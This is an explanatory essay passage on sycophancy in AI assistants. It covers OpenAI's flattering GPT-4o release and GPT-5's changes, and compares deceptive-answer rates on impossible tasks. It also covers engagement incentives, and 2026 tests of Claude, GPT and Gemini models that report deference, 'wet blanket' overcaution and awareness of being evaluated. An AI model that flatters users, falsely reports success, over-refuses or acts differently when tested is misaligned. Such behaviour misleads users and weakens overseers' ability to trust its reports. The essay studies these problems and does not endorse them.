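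The fast model's score on the fixed conversations fell by 64%, similar to the fall among real users, so the improvement was probably not confined to the test prompts. But OpenAI called the A/B figures preliminary, and it had trained and tested the model with the same kind of score. If the scoring missed flattering reviews that left out design flaws, training would not discourage such reviews and the test would not detect them. The figures are also weak evidence about professionals, because many people pay for ChatGPT for personal use.

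GPT-5's fast model was also more accurate than GPT-4o. On typical ChatGPT prompts, with web browsing available, the share of its factual claims that contained errors was 26% lower, and 44% fewer of its answers contained a major error. A language model checked the answers for errors, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time. The two models differed in many ways, so the reduction in flattery may not have caused the gain in accuracy, but OpenAI achieved both in the same model.

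Professionals also need an assistant to admit when it could not do the work. OpenAI gave its reasoning models broken browsing tools, questions about missing images, and coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove.

| Deceptive answers | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |

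During training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure on similar tasks. An engineer might be disappointed to learn that a simulation did not run, but knowing this is far more useful to her than getting invented results. Even after this training, about one in six coding answers was deceptive.

User preference still influenced which model answered a question. ChatGPT used a router to send each question to either the fast model or the reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router partly on which answers people preferred and when they switched models, and partly on measured correctness. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the reasoning model answered 55% correctly without web access and the fast model 46%. If users tend to prefer quick answers even to hard questions, the router could learn to send some hard questions to the less accurate model. Users could reduce this risk by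 asking ChatGPT to think hard.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This suggests that OpenAI lost some user approval by making ChatGPT less flattering. But OpenAI did not publish satisfaction scores alongside its sycophancy figures, so the size of any drop in approval is unknown.

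Other changes could explain the complaints, since GPT-5 brought several new models and a router as well as a new personality. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the commentator thezvi thought that OpenAI had botched the launch, that automatic routing was a poor product for paying users, and that the sycophancy "still isn't great". Someone who wanted GPT-4o back may have missed its flattery, its warmth or just its familiar habits.

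OpenAI tried to restore some of the warmth by making GPT-5 friendlier within weeks and later adding a choice of personalities. Fortune (2026) reported that the company took account of users who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. A small group still begged Altman not to shut GPT-4o down.

The newer models may have become slightly less safe. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, although it did better than the August version. Emotional reliance is different from sycophancy, and the warmer tone may not have caused the change. If users mostly missed the warmth, OpenAI could win back their approval without bringing back the flattery. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a prompt for both firmness and warmth,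 and their results suggest that this is possible.

### Return rates and user signals

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company. By April 2025, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure of success, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told them that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But a higher return rate does not show whether an assistant has become more useful or more flattering. An engineer might return to an assistant that had caught her mistakes, but users also returned more often to HH.

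Competition made these measures more pressing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, and that a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red". Fortune (2025), citing The Information and The Wall Street Journal, reported that he would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. According to the Journal, as cited in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and thought that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena".

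Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. OpenAI's wish to top a voting site makes his reading more plausible, given how Meta had tuned a version of Llama 4 for the same site. But "user signals" could also include evidence of long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI had promised to weigh more heavily after withdrawing HH. The press reports describe OpenAI's goals but don't explain its training methods. More user feedback need not make a model more flattering if another reward penalises flattery strongly enough, an approach OpenAI tried with GPT-5.

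### Written rules and tests

When OpenAI released HH, its Model Spec already told the assistant not to be sycophantic and warned that sycophancy damages trust, as Fortune pointed out at the time. The rule applied to matters of opinion as well as questions of fact. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had not measured whether HH followed the rule.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add such tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release even when A/B results look good. These rules would have helped with HH only if someone had been willing to act on the specialists' impressions. OpenAI has committed to blocking releases on such qualitative evidence when it cannot measure a problem precisely.

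Anthropic measures how well its models follow its constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. It had developed a sycophancy test by 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports on the opposite fault, "wet blanket" answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more of these answers. Measuring both faults matters for professionals, because a model that criticised all the work it was shown would score well on a sycophancy test and still be a poor reviewer.

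### Models in 2026

Other researchers' tests of some current models were less reassuring. With an ordinary prompt, Pulipaka and colleagues found frequent sycophancy in GPT-6 Astra and far more in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Sonnet 5 usually adopted the user's answer. A model can therefore be much better than its predecessor and still often defer to users.

In Google's own testing, the newest Gemini model falls short of the score that Google considers a sign of a well-balanced system, according to БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian version of a November 2026 report by the German broadcaster BR. The report is mainly about a test in Würzburg, where researchers wrote 192 questions in which people justified their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour. The chatbots objected in nine out of ten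 cases, but some agreed with users in morally grey areas, such as telling a partner a white lie to avoid a conflict. The models tested in Würzburg were at least a year old, so the results do not describe the newest assistants.

On professional tasks, the results depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in far less often to specialists in Zhu and colleagues' medical cases than to users in the test by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. But this does not show that the model is less likely to give in on medical questions, because the two studies used different questions and prompts, and only the figure from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad included correct suggestions. To compare professional and everyday use fairly, researchers would need to apply the same kind of pressure to questions that are equally hard for the model.

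Two journalists' informal trials suggest that ChatGPT may now push back more on facts than on the user's feelings. A journalist testing it for TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* mentioned 15 years of experience in technology and claimed that AI-generated writing was easy to spot. ChatGPT credited the journalist with a better-than-average eye but still disputed the claim. It also rejected the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. But after one short conversation, it judged the journalist's intelligence "clearly above average".

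In TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini*, the writer disputed facts about climate change, claimed expertise and cited an invented study. ChatGPT at first called some false claims partly right, then became firmer and broadly kept to the scientific consensus. When the writer threatened to leave, ChatGPT apologised for having been "too defensive". The article also cites a report by UNESCO and University College London that found that many models can state the facts about climate change but quickly abandon them when users object. ChatGPT's firmness in the writer's test is weak evidence against that finding, because the test consisted of a few prompts to one chatbot.

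A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier Claude models to mention that it might be under evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also discusses cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Developers could partly address this problem for sycophancy by sampling real conversations, as OpenAI did in its early A/B tests of GPT-5.

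### Who pays for accuracy

A company that sells subscriptions to the public earns more when people keep coming back, and the experience with HH suggests that flattery can make them return more often. Advertising would probably strengthen this incentive, because people who visit more often see more advertisements. But obvious flattery also hurts the business. HH embarrassed OpenAI within days, and some users who stop trusting an assistant will look for another.

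Business customers have stronger reasons to pay for accuracy, because mistakes harm their business and they can pool what their staff learn. If one engineer would have to follow up about 70 answers from each of two assistants to tell which is more accurate, a firm with 35 engineers could have each of them follow up two answers from each assistant. The firm could also ask senior staff to grade the work without telling them which assistant produced it, as OpenAI did with GDPval.

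Firms do not always choose so carefully. A manager may buy the assistant that staff enjoy most or the one at the top of a public ranking, and then users' approval again determines the choice. Some business customers put an assistant into their own consumer products, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that such customers may want it to keep people on their platforms for longer.

When one model serves both the public and businesses, a company's incentive to make it more candid depends on how much revenue each group brings in and how strongly each reacts. If the public brings in twice as much revenue as businesses, and a more candid default loses 1% of the public's revenue, business revenue must rise by more than 2% for total revenue to increase. A company can reduce this conflict by giving businesses a separate product with a more candid default. But if both products use a model tuned on the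 public's ratings, giving the business product a different prompt may affect the model's tone more than its tendency to agree with users.
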